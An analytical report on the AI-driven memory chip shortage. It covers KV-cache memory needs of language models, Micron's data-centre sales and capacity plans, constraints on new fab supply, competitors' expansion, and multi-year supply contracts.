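Since 2025, the buyers most willing to pay high memory prices have been companies that run AI models. They need so much memory because a language model has to reread a very large store of numbers for every word it writes, and part of that store grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model.

### Where an AI system keeps its data

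A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. To run the model, a data centre loads the weights into the memory of specialized processors called accelerators, most of which Nvidia designs. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the accelerators read the weights and the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far.

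This reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly released 2024 model, has about 70 billion weights, which fill 141 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H200 accelerator reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it would need 29 milliseconds to read all the weights once. A single user would get at most 34 tokens a second, however fast the chip could calculate. Operators compensate by serving many users at once, because one pass through the weights can produce the next token for all of them. But each user has a separate KV cache, and the accelerators have to read every one.

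Data centres keep the data at three levels, with the fastest and most expensive memory closest to the accelerator. The HBM and DRAM speeds in the table come from Nvidia's specifications for its 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, and the last row is based on one fast SSD. The final column shows the time to read 43 gigabytes, about the size of the KV cache for a very long conversation.

| Level | What it mainly holds | Reading speed | Time to read 43 gigabytes |
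|---|---|---|---|
| HBM beside the accelerator | Weights and the cache for conversations in progress | 22 terabytes a second | 2 milliseconds |
| Server DRAM | Cache that does not fit in HBM, and running programs | 1.2 terabytes a second | 36 milliseconds |
| Solid-state drive | Documents, saved models and older cache | 14 gigabytes a second | 3 seconds |

An accelerator that had to read the cache from an SSD for every token would be too slow to be useful. But if a user comes back after lunch, a single three-second delay while the cache moves into HBM is acceptable.

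Training a model takes more memory than running the finished one. In a common training method, the developer stores each weight with a correction to it and running averages, which takes about 16 bytes per weight. A 70-billion-weight model therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, plus memory for the intermediate results of each training step.

### How much memory one conversation takes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter to them, and then draw information from the values of those tokens. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the system stores them instead of computing them again for every new token. The size of this cache in bytes is:

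2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. Each layer keeps several sets of keys and values, called key-value heads, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

Meta's published configuration for Llama 3.1 70B lists 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, the cache needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes, per token. The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, and a cache for that many tokens takes up 42.9 gigabytes.

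A Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so it could hold this model's weights and the caches of at most three users with texts of that length.

The cache grows much more slowly than the model. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the same family, has nearly six times as many weights but only 126 layers, with the same number and size of key-value heads, so its cache takes 516 kilobytes a token, 1.6 times as much. Text length matters more, since doubling it doubles the cache.

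### Many users, long contexts and agents

The next table shows the 70-billion-weight model's cache size per user multiplied by the number of simultaneous users. The context is all the text the model is working on for one user, including documents and its earlier answers.

| Context | Cache per user | 100 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 2.7 gigabytes | 268 gigabytes | 2.7 terabytes |
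| 32,768 tokens | 10.7 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes | 10.7 terabytes |
| 131,072 tokens | 42.9 gigabytes | 4.3 terabytes | 42.9 terabytes |

With 100 users and short contexts, the caches take up nearly twice as much memory as the weights. At the longest context, they take up 30 times as much.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, shift usage towards the larger memory requirements at the bottom of the table. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and adds the results to its context. It may also split the job among several copies of the model, each with its own cache. Ten copies with 32,768 tokens each need 107 gigabytes in total, 40 times as much as one person's short chat.

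Agents also spend time waiting, for example for a test program to finish. While an agent waits, the operator can leave its cache in HBM, move it to DRAM or an SSD, or delete it and recompute it later. For a full context on the 70-billion-weight model, recomputing takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or around ten seconds on eight of Nvidia's older H100 accelerators running at half their top speed. Loading the cache from one SSD takes three seconds and leaves the accelerators free for other users.

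AI companies therefore now buy storage to hold these caches, a purpose that hardly existed a few years ago. In December 2025, Micron was preparing a 245-terabyte SSD for large cloud customers, and each drive could hold about 5,700 of these full-length caches. 鲍 reports that Micron expects this use and the replacement of hard disks to keep expanding the SSD market.

The programs that agents run need memory too. Mehrotra said on the June call, according to AllMind, that data centres were adding racks of ordinary processors to direct agents and run their programs, and racks of storage to hold their contexts. This fits Vaidyanathan's account of a shortage of ordinary servers.

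An operator would like to have as much memory as the formula gives, but it can manage with less. Most conversations are short, users who send the same opening instructions can share that part of the cache, and some newer models compress the cache to a fraction of this size. High DRAM prices also give operators good reason to use SSDs, recompute more or limit the length of contexts. At the average price of $1.90 per gigabit, a 43-gigabyte cache takes up about $650 worth of DRAM, compared with less than $90 at the old price of 25 cents.

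### Memory per accelerator and per rack

Nvidia now sells its accelerators mainly in racks, cabinets that each hold 72 accelerators working almost as a single machine. The table compares recent generations using Nvidia's specifications. The H100 figures are based on a rack of four eight-accelerator servers, a common arrangement. "Other DRAM" is the memory attached to the rack's ordinary processors.

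| Rack | HBM per accelerator | HBM reading speed per accelerator | HBM per rack | Other DRAM per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100 servers (2022), 32 accelerators | 80 gigabytes | 3.35 terabytes a second | 2.6 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| GB200 (2024), 72 accelerators | 186 gigabytes | 8 terabytes a second | 13.4 terabytes | 17 terabytes |
| GB300 (2025), 72 accelerators | 288 gigabytes | 8 terabytes a second | 20 terabytes | 17 terabytes |
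| Vera Rubin (2026), 72 accelerators | 288 gigabytes | 22 terabytes a second | 20.7 terabytes | 54 terabytes |

A Vera Rubin rack contains about 75 terabytes of DRAM of all kinds, as much as 4,700 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Its HBM could hold the 70-billion-weight model and about 480 full-length caches.

The amount of HBM per accelerator grew 3.6-fold between 2022 and 2025, but in 2026 only its speed improved. Micron's version of HBM4, the newest type, transfers more than 11 gigabits a second over each of its 2,048 data connections, or about 2.8 terabytes a second per stack. Eight of these 36-gigabyte stacks give the Rubin accelerator its 288 gigabytes of memory and its bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second.

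The other DRAM more than tripled in the same step, from 17 to 54 terabytes. This is low-power DRAM, a type originally designed for phones, and data centres and phone makers compete for the same factory output. In December 2025, Micron was sending customers samples of a 192-gigabyte low-power module that it said would allow more than 50 terabytes per rack, which is consistent with Nvidia's figure. It also said such modules use a third as much power as standard server memory. Futurum Research's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026) reports that Micron expects low-power memory to make up a growing share of the DRAM in data centres.

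Other chip designers are doing the same. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, specifies 432 gigabytes of HBM4 for its MI455X accelerator and 31 terabytes for a rack of 72. These figures come from companies that buy memory or design products around it. They show how much each machine needs, but total demand also depends on how many machines customers order.

### What Micron's data-centre sales show

Micron's sales to data centres grew sharply in the past year. The table combines figures for its two data-centre units, including those from its June 2026 results (Micron, 2026) and the September results that 박 reported.

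| Quarter ending | Cloud memory | Core data centre | Both as a share of Micron's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $4.5 billion | $1.6 billion | 54% |
| November 2025 | $5.3 billion | $2.4 billion | 56% |
| May 2026 | $13.8 billion | $11.5 billion | 61% |
| September 2026 | $16.3 billion | $18.0 billion | 63% |

The two units' combined revenue in the latest quarter was 5.6 times its level a year earlier. Their share of Micron's revenue rose by only nine percentage points, because revenue also rose sharply in the units that sell to makers of phones, PCs and cars. Futurum Research's figures for the spring quarter show that cloud memory revenue and revenue from cars and embedded devices were each 4.1 times their level a year earlier, while mobile and PC revenue was 3.5 times as high. Carmakers were paying higher prices, which data centres had helped to push up, rather than seeking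 four times as much memory.

SSDs account for part of the core unit's faster growth. Micron's SSD sales to data centres rose from over $5 billion in the spring quarter to nearly $10 billion in the summer, more than ten times their level a year earlier. They made up over half of the core unit's summer revenue and more than two-thirds of Micron's total NAND revenue.

Estimates in bits are a better guide to demand than revenue because they exclude price. In June, Micron estimated that the industry would ship more than twice as much DRAM and NAND to data centres in 2026 as in 2024. Total DRAM shipments grew only about 50% over the same period, judging by Micron's estimates for each year. If data centres took 40% of all DRAM in 2024, a share chosen only for illustration, and their DRAM volume then doubled, they took about three-quarters of the DRAM the industry added, and everyone else's supply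 grew by only about 10% a year. If their starting share was 50%, everyone else got almost no additional DRAM.

This estimate comes from a seller, but it is based on chips shipped, which are harder to inflate than a forecast of demand. TrendForce's finding that memory makers allocated most of their new capacity to servers also supports it.

Micron expects this growth to continue, with worldwide server shipments rising by a high-teens percentage in 2027, as in 2026. For 2026, it forecast mid-teens percentage growth in traditional servers and faster growth in servers with accelerators. If memory per server also rises, server demand for DRAM should grow faster than the 20-odd percent a year that Micron expects for total supply. For example, 18% growth in servers and 10% growth in memory per server would raise server demand for DRAM by 30%.

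### How fast Micron expects HBM to grow

Micron has twice brought forward the date when it expects the worldwide HBM market to reach $100 billion a year. The original date was 2030. In December 2025 Micron changed it to 2028, which implied growth of around 40% a year from about $35 billion in 2025. By June 2026 it expected HBM sales to exceed $100 billion in 2027, according to Futurum Research, whose note was written partly with AI. That implies growth of about 70% a year.

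These forecasts are in dollars, so they do not show how much more HBM customers will receive. The higher prices in Micron's 2027 HBM contracts could alone explain much of the change since December. That month, Micron called the $100 billion forecast remarkable because it was larger than the entire DRAM market of 2024. But the world spent $193 billion on DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate $100 billion in annual HBM sales would be 13% of DRAM revenue.

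Micron's forecast that HBM will outgrow conventional DRAM through 2028 is less certain. The rack specifications suggest the opposite for 2026, as HBM per rack barely increased while the other DRAM tripled. Counterpoint also estimates that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter, although largely because conventional DRAM prices rose more steeply.

Micron may still be right. Conventional DRAM includes the memory in phones and PCs, whose unit sales are falling, so HBM can outgrow the whole category even if it grows more slowly than the DRAM in AI servers. HBM demand also rises with every extra accelerator, whereas much conventional DRAM goes into machines without accelerators. The pause in the growth of HBM per accelerator may also be short. EconoTimes reports that Micron's roadmap has HBM4E arriving in 2027 and HBM6 in 2030, and 鲍 describes a customized version of HBM4E that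 Micron is developing with Nvidia for Nvidia's next accelerators.

Micron's HBM revenue grew faster than its total revenue in the summer quarter. This is limited evidence that AI data centres need more memory, because Micron was supplying HBM to more customers and may have taken sales from its competitors.

### What the buyers are spending

The strongest evidence from outside the memory industry is how much its largest customers spend. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Google's parent Alphabet $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the total is $505 billion, about 70% more than the three companies spent in 2025. Microsoft, whose accounting year ends in June, spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

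These companies buy memory and gain nothing from making it look scarce, so their plans are better evidence of demand than a seller's forecast. But they have their own reason to sound ambitious, because investors and customers want to see them keeping up in AI.

The budgets also cover land, buildings, power equipment and processors, and they are in dollars. By TrendForce's estimates, conventional DRAM cost about 3.6 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025. A company that raised its DRAM budget by 70% over that time could have bought less than half as many bits. Cloud companies can only have bought more bits if they gave memory a larger share of their budgets, spent more than they had planned, or paid less than the published prices. When a cloud company raises its spending plans, some of the increase may only cover higher memory prices, and it would be circular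 to count that part as new demand for chips.

By June, customers had committed $22 billion to secure future supply from Micron, according to Reuters' *Micron forecasts strong quarterly results on soaring memory chip demand* (2026). By September, they had committed $32 billion, most of it in cash. Micron reported these figures itself, but deposits show more commitment than plans do because buyers are putting up their own money. Futurum Research also reports that customers have asked for more HBM than Micron can supply through 2028, though those requests may include some over-ordering.

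OpenAI planned to obtain up to 900,000 wafers a month from Samsung and SK Hynix, the largest figure from any buyer and almost 70% of the two companies' combined capacity in February 2026. The figure is one of the least reliable, because it rested on letters of intent, signed in October 2025, that did not oblige anyone to buy or sell.

The cost makes deliveries on that scale hard to believe. Samsung and SK Hynix together earned about $128 billion from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $33,000 for each wafer they could process. At that rate, 900,000 wafers a month would cost about $355 billion a year, nearly as much as Amazon and Alphabet's combined planned spending for 2026. OpenAI might negotiate a lower price, and the letters gave 900,000 as a maximum. Even so, the two makers could not have supplied close to that amount in 2026 while also serving the rest of the market. A forecast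 for 2027 or 2028 should not count the plan as 900,000 wafers of monthly demand.

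## Why supply is slow to catch up

Micron expects the industry's shipments to grow by only 20-odd percent a year through 2028, even though memory makers earn more per wafer than ever. Cleanrooms are slow to build, and each new manufacturing process adds fewer bits than the last. HBM also takes wafers that would otherwise yield about three times as many bits.

### From groundbreaking to useful output

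Mehrotra says in CEOInterviews' *Sanjay Mehrotra on memory supply shortage* that a new factory, or fab, takes three or four years to go from "shovel in the ground" to its first wafers. Micron's first Idaho fab, ID1, will take longer. The company broke ground in September 2022 and expects the first wafers in mid-2027. Part of the delay came from Micron's decision to cut spending during the 2023 slump, which pushed back its American fabs, according to Shilov (2024) in *Micron: U.S. Fabs Will Start Operating in 2026 - 2029*.

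Chipmaking machines can be installed only after builders have put up the shell and the cleanroom, with its air filters and its supplies of pure water and gases. Micron broke ground on a 300,000-square-foot cleanroom in Hiroshima, Japan, in July 2026 and will start installing machines in the second half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026).

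The first wafers then spend months in production, and customers test the chips before they buy them in volume. Christopher Moore, a Micron marketing vice president, says in Wccftech's *Why Consumers Have Gotten the Memory Shortage Narrative All Wrong* that AI customers' high standards have made this testing longer. He expects no meaningful effect from Micron's expansion until 2028. Mehrotra similarly said in his prepared remarks in September, which Swain quotes, that output from new fabs becomes more meaningful "starting a few quarters after initial output".

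Suppose a new fab starts its first wafers in the summer of 2027, adds machines every quarter, and ships the chips two quarters after starting each wafer. Its first chips would ship that winter, and its output would then rise slowly as the added machines came into use.

| Quarter | Wafers started per month | Wafers' worth of chips shipped per month |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2027 | 5,000 | 0 |
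| October–December 2027 | 10,000 | 0 |
| January–March 2028 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| April–June 2028 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| July–September 2028 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| October–December 2028 | 50,000 | 30,000 |

Over 2028 the fab ships an average of about 16,000 wafers' worth of chips a month, a third of the number it is starting each month by December. Samsung and SK Hynix together can already process about 1.3 million wafers a month, so a fab like this would add just over 1% to their output that year.

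In Taiwan, Micron skipped the slowest stage, constructing the building, by buying an existing one. In January 2026 it agreed to pay the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip $1.8 billion for a site at Tongluo with a 300,000-square-foot cleanroom, the same size as the one Micron is building at Hiroshima. Micron reportedly expects meaningful shipments from Tongluo by mid-2027, about a year and a half after the deal. This timeline is good evidence that construction is the main bottleneck. But few chipmakers have a cleanroom to sell, and the one at Tongluo had been used to make other chips.

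### Permits, workers, power and machines

On its June 2026 call, Micron said fabs are slow to come online because of long construction times worldwide, too few workers in critical trades, complex rules and permits, and the need for more energy infrastructure. The transcript on the brokerage site Moomoo has no figures for any of these, but Micron's project at Clay, New York, shows roughly how long permits and preparation can take.

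Micron announced that project in October 2022, and in September 2025 the company said it was still under environmental review. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Micron's US$250 billion memory push sharpens three-way race* that the company poured the first concrete on 9 July 2026. The first wafers are due in 2030, about eight years after the announcement.

*Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026) describes the New York project as ahead of schedule, but that schedule had slipped. In June 2024, Micron expected its new American fabs to start operating between 2026 and 2029. The range is now 2027 to 2030.

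Electricity is a serious constraint on a project of this size. The environmental review estimated that the four planned New York fabs would eventually use around 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 1.8 gigawatts. Fabs also compete with AI data centres, including those that will use their chips, for electricians, pipefitters and grid connections.

Machine deliveries seem to be a smaller problem so far. Micron brought forward its equipment orders in December 2025, according to MarketBeat (2025). The next month Lam Research, a large chip equipment maker, told investors that a lack of cleanroom space was limiting how much equipment the industry could install. Lam would sell more machines if chipmakers had more room, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage of space. Machines could become the bottleneck later, when several cleanrooms open around the same time. Only the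 Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

Micron is also securing its supply of blank silicon wafers. In July 2026 it put $500 million into GlobalWafers' plant in Sherman, Texas, with a ten-year supply deal (James, 2026, *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion*). The deal met the conditions GlobalWafers' chief executive had set for expanding the plant.

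Money and urgency can speed up new fabs only slightly. Micron has brought its schedules forward by months, in a period when memory prices rose several times over. In September 2025 it expected ID1's first wafers in the second half of 2027, and three months later it changed that to mid-2027. It has also moved its second Idaho fab, ID2, from some time after 2028 to the end of 2028.

### Smaller gains from each new process

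Moving existing lines to newer processes is faster than building new factories, but Micron told analysts in June that these moves now bring smaller gains than they used to. Each DRAM cell needs a capacitor large enough to hold a readable charge, so engineers have to make capacitors taller and narrower as cells shrink, and each shrink is harder than the last.

Micron's announcements of its last three DRAM processes show the decline:

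| Process | Announced | Gain in bits for the same area |
|---|---|---|
| 1-alpha | January 2021 | 40% |
| 1-beta | November 2022 | 35% |
| 1-gamma | February 2025 | 30% |

The time between new processes has also grown. A 35% gain after 21 months works out to about 19% a year, and a 30% gain after 27 months to only about 12%. These rates are rough because Micron was not at exactly the same stage of production at each announcement.

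If new processes increase bits per wafer by 12% a year, the industry needs about 11% more wafers each year to ship 24% more bits (1.24/1.12 = 1.11). Samsung and SK Hynix alone would have to add capacity for roughly 140,000 wafers a month each year. Memory makers therefore need almost as much growth from new capacity as from better processes, even before accounting for the shift to HBM.

Micron's 1-gamma process and other recent processes were due to supply most of its DRAM bits by mid-2026, so the company has already had much of the benefit of 1-gamma. Its next DRAM and NAND processes will not enter volume production until the second half of 2027, according to 鲍, so they can add little supply before 2028.

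Newer processes also generally need more cleanroom space per wafer because they involve more steps and therefore more machines. A full cleanroom that switches to one may process fewer wafers as a result. Micron says its Hiroshima expansion will support the move to newer processes. Some of that space will probably keep existing output from falling, so the added square footage would overstate the added supply.

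### How HBM crowds out other DRAM

In comments reported by S&P Global (2026) in June, Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, said HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM. He said this ratio, which the industry calls the trade ratio, rises with each generation.

Memory supply is slow to catch up partly because an HBM chip's vertical connections and wide data interface take up space that could otherwise hold memory. Stacking also wastes chips, since one bad layer can make a whole stack of 12 fail. If each layer has a 99% chance of working after assembly, 89% of stacks work (0.99¹²), and at 98% only 78% do. Makers can repair some faults, but taller stacks have more that can go wrong.

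Suppose the industry has 100 wafers, all making conventional DRAM and each holding one unit of bits. The table shows the effect of moving some wafers to HBM.

| Wafers moved to HBM | Trade ratio | Conventional bits | HBM bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 to 1 | 90 | 3.3 | 93.3 |
| 10 | 4 to 1 | 90 | 2.5 | 92.5 |
| 13.3 | 4 to 1 | 86.7 | 3.3 | 90 |

At a trade ratio (*r*) of three to one, moving 10 wafers cuts conventional bits by 10% and total bits by 6.7%. In general, total bits fall by the share of wafers moved, multiplied by 1 − 1/*r*. The last row shows how a rising ratio reduces supply for other buyers. At four to one, the industry has to move a third more wafers to make the same amount of HBM, so conventional supply falls by 13.3% instead of 10%.

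Because of the same ratio, AI machines use more wafer capacity than their memory sizes alone would indicate. The 20.7 terabytes of HBM in a Vera Rubin rack require as many wafers as about 62 terabytes of conventional DRAM. Including its other DRAM, the rack uses as much wafer capacity as the memory for about 7,300 laptops, although it holds only as many bits as the memory in 4,700.

Better manufacturing can offset some of this. S&P Global reports that HBM4 yields (the share of stacks that work) were improving faster than Micron had expected. Micron makes HBM4 on its older 1-beta process and will move to 1-gamma for HBM4E in 2027. The newer process will fit more bits on each HBM wafer, but HBM will then compete with Micron's most advanced conventional DRAM for the same production lines.

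The shortage also affects NAND. Micron said in June that suppliers were converting NAND cleanrooms to DRAM, which limited NAND output. A shortage of the DRAM used with AI processors can therefore raise the price of phone storage, which uses NAND.

### Why makers may hesitate over HBM

If HBM uses three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, it must sell for three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. It also costs more to stack and test. A 36-gigabyte HBM stack holds 288 gigabits, so making one uses wafer capacity that could produce about 864 gigabits of conventional DRAM. That much conventional DRAM would have sold for $216 at the old price of 25 cents a gigabit, and would sell for about $1,640 at $1.90 a gigabit, the recent average across all DRAM.

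HBM prices could not keep up with conventional DRAM prices because makers had fixed them in advance. By December 2025, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM. Contract prices for conventional DRAM then rose to about 3.6 times their late-2025 level by summer 2026, so a maker that had promised wafers to HBM customers was giving up more profitable sales of conventional DRAM.

The higher prices in Micron's 2027 HBM contracts should narrow the profitability gap, as 박 reported, but Micron did not say they would close it. The gap could widen again if conventional memory prices keep rising through 2027, because Micron will have fixed most of that year's HBM prices.

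Memory makers still have good reasons to supply HBM. A company that stopped supplying Nvidia for a year of better margins elsewhere might struggle to win back its place in the next accelerator. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, said on the *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call* that Micron aims to keep its share of the HBM market in line with its share of DRAM overall. It therefore does not plan to put every available wafer into HBM or to retreat from it.

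Making less HBM would help buyers of conventional memory. If makers in the three-to-one example moved the 10 HBM wafers back to conventional production, conventional supply would rise by 11% and total bits by 7%, without a new cleanroom. But AI companies would have no HBM. Smaller shifts would move part of the shortage from ordinary servers and PCs to accelerators, whose buyers would presumably offer higher prices to get the wafers back.

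### When Micron's new factories will matter

The next table gives the latest dates for Micron's main projects, mostly from 鲍's report on its September 2026 call. The last column is an estimate that adds a few quarters to the first-output date, in line with Micron's description of the ramp.

| Project | Main output | First output | Likely to matter from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore packaging plant | HBM stacks | Early 2027 | 2027 |
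| Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Meaningful shipments by mid-2027 | Mid-2027 |
| ID1, Idaho | DRAM | Mid-2027 | 2028 |
| New Singapore fab | NAND | Second half of 2028 | 2029 |
| Hiroshima expansion, Japan | DRAM, including HBM | Late 2028 | 2029 |
| ID2, Idaho | DRAM | Late 2028 | Second half of 2029 |
| First New York fab | DRAM | 2030 | 2031 |

Only Tongluo and ID1 will add many DRAM wafers before the end of 2028. The Singapore packaging plant will assemble HBM from chips made elsewhere, so it can relieve a packaging bottleneck but will not add wafers. These dates support the supply side of Micron's forecast that 2028 will be difficult.

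Producing wafers at Hiroshima in 2028 looks optimistic, because the site will receive its first machines in the second half of that year, leaving at most six months to install them and start production. *마이크론, 日 히로시마에 14조 투자…차세대 D램·HBM 생산기지 구축* (권, 2026) cites Japanese reports of a target of shipping products in 2028, which would be even harder. *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the expansion costs ¥1.5 trillion, or about $9.3 billion. Japan's government will contribute up to ¥536 billion for equipment and research.

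Micron's New York fabs will mainly affect supply in the 2030s. The second is due in 2033 and the fourth not until 2045, according to a syracuse.com schedule that TrendForce reported. In July 2026 Micron raised its planned American investment to more than $250 billion through 2035 to support its goal of making 40% of its DRAM in the United States. Most of that money cannot affect a shortage in 2027 or 2028.

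### What Samsung, SK Hynix and the Chinese makers are adding

The two Korean companies are further along with some of their plants. SK Hynix opened the cleanroom of M15X, a new DRAM plant at Cheongju, in October 2025 and planned to use it largely for HBM. In January 2026 the company moved up the opening of its first Yongin fab by three months, to February 2027. If Yongin ramps up at the pace Micron describes, it should start adding meaningful supply in late 2027 or 2028.

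In November 2025, Samsung decided to resume building P5, its fifth plant at Pyeongtaek, after stopping work there in early 2024. It planned to start operating the plant in 2028. Until then, Samsung can install more machines in the unfinished parts of P4, the plant next door, and convert older lines.

These plants need to be large. The 11% annual growth calculated above would raise Samsung and SK Hynix's combined capacity from 1.3 million wafers a month in early 2026 to about 1.6 million by early 2028. The extra 300,000 is nearly half of SK Hynix's starting capacity.

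Export controls limit what the Korean companies can do in China, where Samsung makes NAND and SK Hynix makes DRAM and NAND. In 2025 the US government withdrew their standing permission to bring American equipment into their factories there, then gave them annual approval for 2026. Officials said they intended to let the factories keep operating but not to license expansion or upgrades. SK Hynix therefore has to add its most advanced DRAM capacity elsewhere.

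CXMT is the most likely source of extra DRAM outside the three large makers. At the end of 2025 it applied to list its shares in Shanghai to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) for production lines and research. Most industry estimates from around that time put its capacity at 250,000–300,000 wafers a month.

CXMT's revenue provides a rough check on published estimates of its wafer output. Its DRAM revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 9% of the worldwide total. At the $33,000 per wafer that Samsung and SK Hynix averaged, CXMT would have needed about 175,000 wafers a month. It probably needed more, because it has no large HBM business and uses older processes, and so likely earns much less per wafer. The published estimates are therefore plausible.

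The world can process about 2 million DRAM wafers a month, assuming each maker's share of wafer capacity roughly matches its share of revenue. Another 100,000 a month from CXMT would add about 5% to wafer capacity and somewhat less to bit output. That would help PC and phone makers but could not by itself close the 15–20% gap that JPMorgan estimates for the next two years.

Chinese memory makers also have trouble buying chipmaking equipment. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted equipment for advanced DRAM and for NAND with 128 or more layers. The Netherlands does not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. Micron uses EUV to make its 1-gamma DRAM, while CXMT has to print comparable patterns in several passes on older machines, which costs more and tends to lower yields.

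The US government has restricted YMTC's purchases of American technology since December 2022, when it added the NAND maker to its Entity List. YMTC has kept expanding, partly with Chinese equipment. In September 2025 it set up a company with 20.7 billion yuan of capital for a third phase of its Wuhan site, with production expected around 2027. YMTC has also been working on DRAM, so it may not use all of the new space for NAND.

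Even if China's makers can produce the chips, foreign buyers may not take them. PC and server makers need months to test memory from a new supplier. From December 2027, a US law will bar federal agencies from buying many electronic products that contain CXMT or YMTC chips, and some companies that sell to the government may find it simpler to avoid those chips in all their products. Chinese buyers face no such obstacle, and each order they move to CXMT or YMTC frees chips from other makers for other buyers.

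### Are makers holding back on purpose?

A few companies control most of the supply and have profited greatly from the shortage, so customers suspect them of deliberately building too little. Fortune (2026) puts the three largest makers' share of DRAM production at about 95%. That looks too high now that CXMT has 9% of DRAM revenue, but the market is still concentrated.

The industry's history also gives reason for suspicion. Between 2004 and 2006, Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix) and two other makers agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating. A later lawsuit accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of jointly limiting supply from 2016, but in 2022 an appeals court upheld its dismissal, finding that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged an agreement.

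Companies can restrain supply without any agreement between them, as Micron did in 2023, when it was losing billions of dollars and could not sell all it made. It told investors that it was managing capital spending, the introduction of new processes and wafer starts "to reduce our bit supply and align it with demand". Later that year, it called these actions "prudent and timely".

Those decisions made the current shortage worse. Without the 2023 cuts, ID1 might already be producing wafers, and without the pause at P5, Samsung might have had another plant before 2028. Neither company could easily have known in 2023 how much memory AI would need, but their caution now makes buyers pay more and contributes to the makers' record profits.

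Micron does not appear to be holding back on capital spending now. The table compares that spending with its revenue. The 2025 figures come from Micron's results for that year.

| Period | Capital spending | Revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | $13.8 billion | $37.4 billion | 37% |
| Fiscal 2026 | about $28 billion | $133.2 billion | 21% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 (planned) | about $25 billion | about $123 billion | 20% |

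The fiscal 2026 total is an estimate. Micron spent $7.1 billion in the spring quarter, and the gap between its operating and free cash flow implies another $10.8 billion in the summer. The estimate assumes that it spent $4.9 billion in each of the first two quarters, as it did in the summer quarter of 2025. The revenue figure for the first half of fiscal 2027 is also an estimate, equal to twice the midpoint of Micron's first-quarter forecast.

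Micron has also repeatedly raised its capital spending plans. In December 2025 it expected to spend about $20 billion in fiscal 2026. By March it had raised that to more than $25 billion, above the $22.4 billion analysts had expected, and said fiscal 2027 spending would be more than $10 billion higher, according to Bloomberg Government's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). That implied at least $35 billion for fiscal 2027. Under its latest plans, spending that year should exceed $50 billion. Long-term contracts make building less risky, and customers' deposits under them help pay for it.

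Spending in dollars is a better measure of effort than spending as a share of revenue, which falls from 37% to about 20% in the last column. Revenue rose mainly because of prices, and a fab does not cost five times as much to build when its chips sell for five times as much. Dollar spending still overstates new capacity, because construction costs have risen and some of the money goes to newer processes.

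Micron has enough free cash flow to spend more, but a fab started on bare ground at the end of 2026 would not produce its first wafers until around 2030, based on Mehrotra's estimate of three to four years. Extra money now might bring some machines or openings forward by a few months, or buy another site like Tongluo, but it could not eliminate the shortage in 2027. A maker that builds too much also risks opening its fabs during the next glut.

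Any maker that held back while the others expanded would also risk losing market share when their fabs opened. All three are building at once, which makes a joint effort to keep supply short seem unlikely, though each may still be building less than its customers would like.

The complaint is stronger for NAND. Micron expects its own NAND supply to grow more slowly than the industry's in 2026, even though its NAND prices rose about 30% in one quarter, and its new Singapore fab will not start production until the second half of 2028. Makers could favour DRAM without any secret agreement, simply because they expect it to earn more, but SSD buyers get fewer chips either way.

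## How customers booked Micron's output for 2027 and beyond

With little new supply due before 2028, large customers have been reserving memory years ahead. By September 2026, Micron had promised more than 75% of its 2027 output to customers. It had also signed 26 strategic customer agreements (SCAs), multi-year contracts that oblige a customer to pay for a set volume. By contrast, a note to Micron's fiscal 2025 accounts, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*, describes substantially all of its customer contracts as short-term.

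### How an agreement works

Under an SCA, a customer commits to buy a set volume each year. Most SCAs run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, while those with carmakers and their suppliers generally last three. The agreements are take-or-pay, so the customer must pay for the full committed volume even if it no longer wants the chips. Sadana, the chief business officer, said on the *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call* that no clause lets a customer cancel.

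The largest agreements set a floor and a ceiling for the price. Every quarter, Micron and the customer negotiate a price within that range based on market conditions. For existing products, the ceiling is the market price of April to June 2026, according to the June call transcript in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. Newer products, such as the next generation of HBM, will cost more. Some other agreements have fixed prices, and others follow the market.

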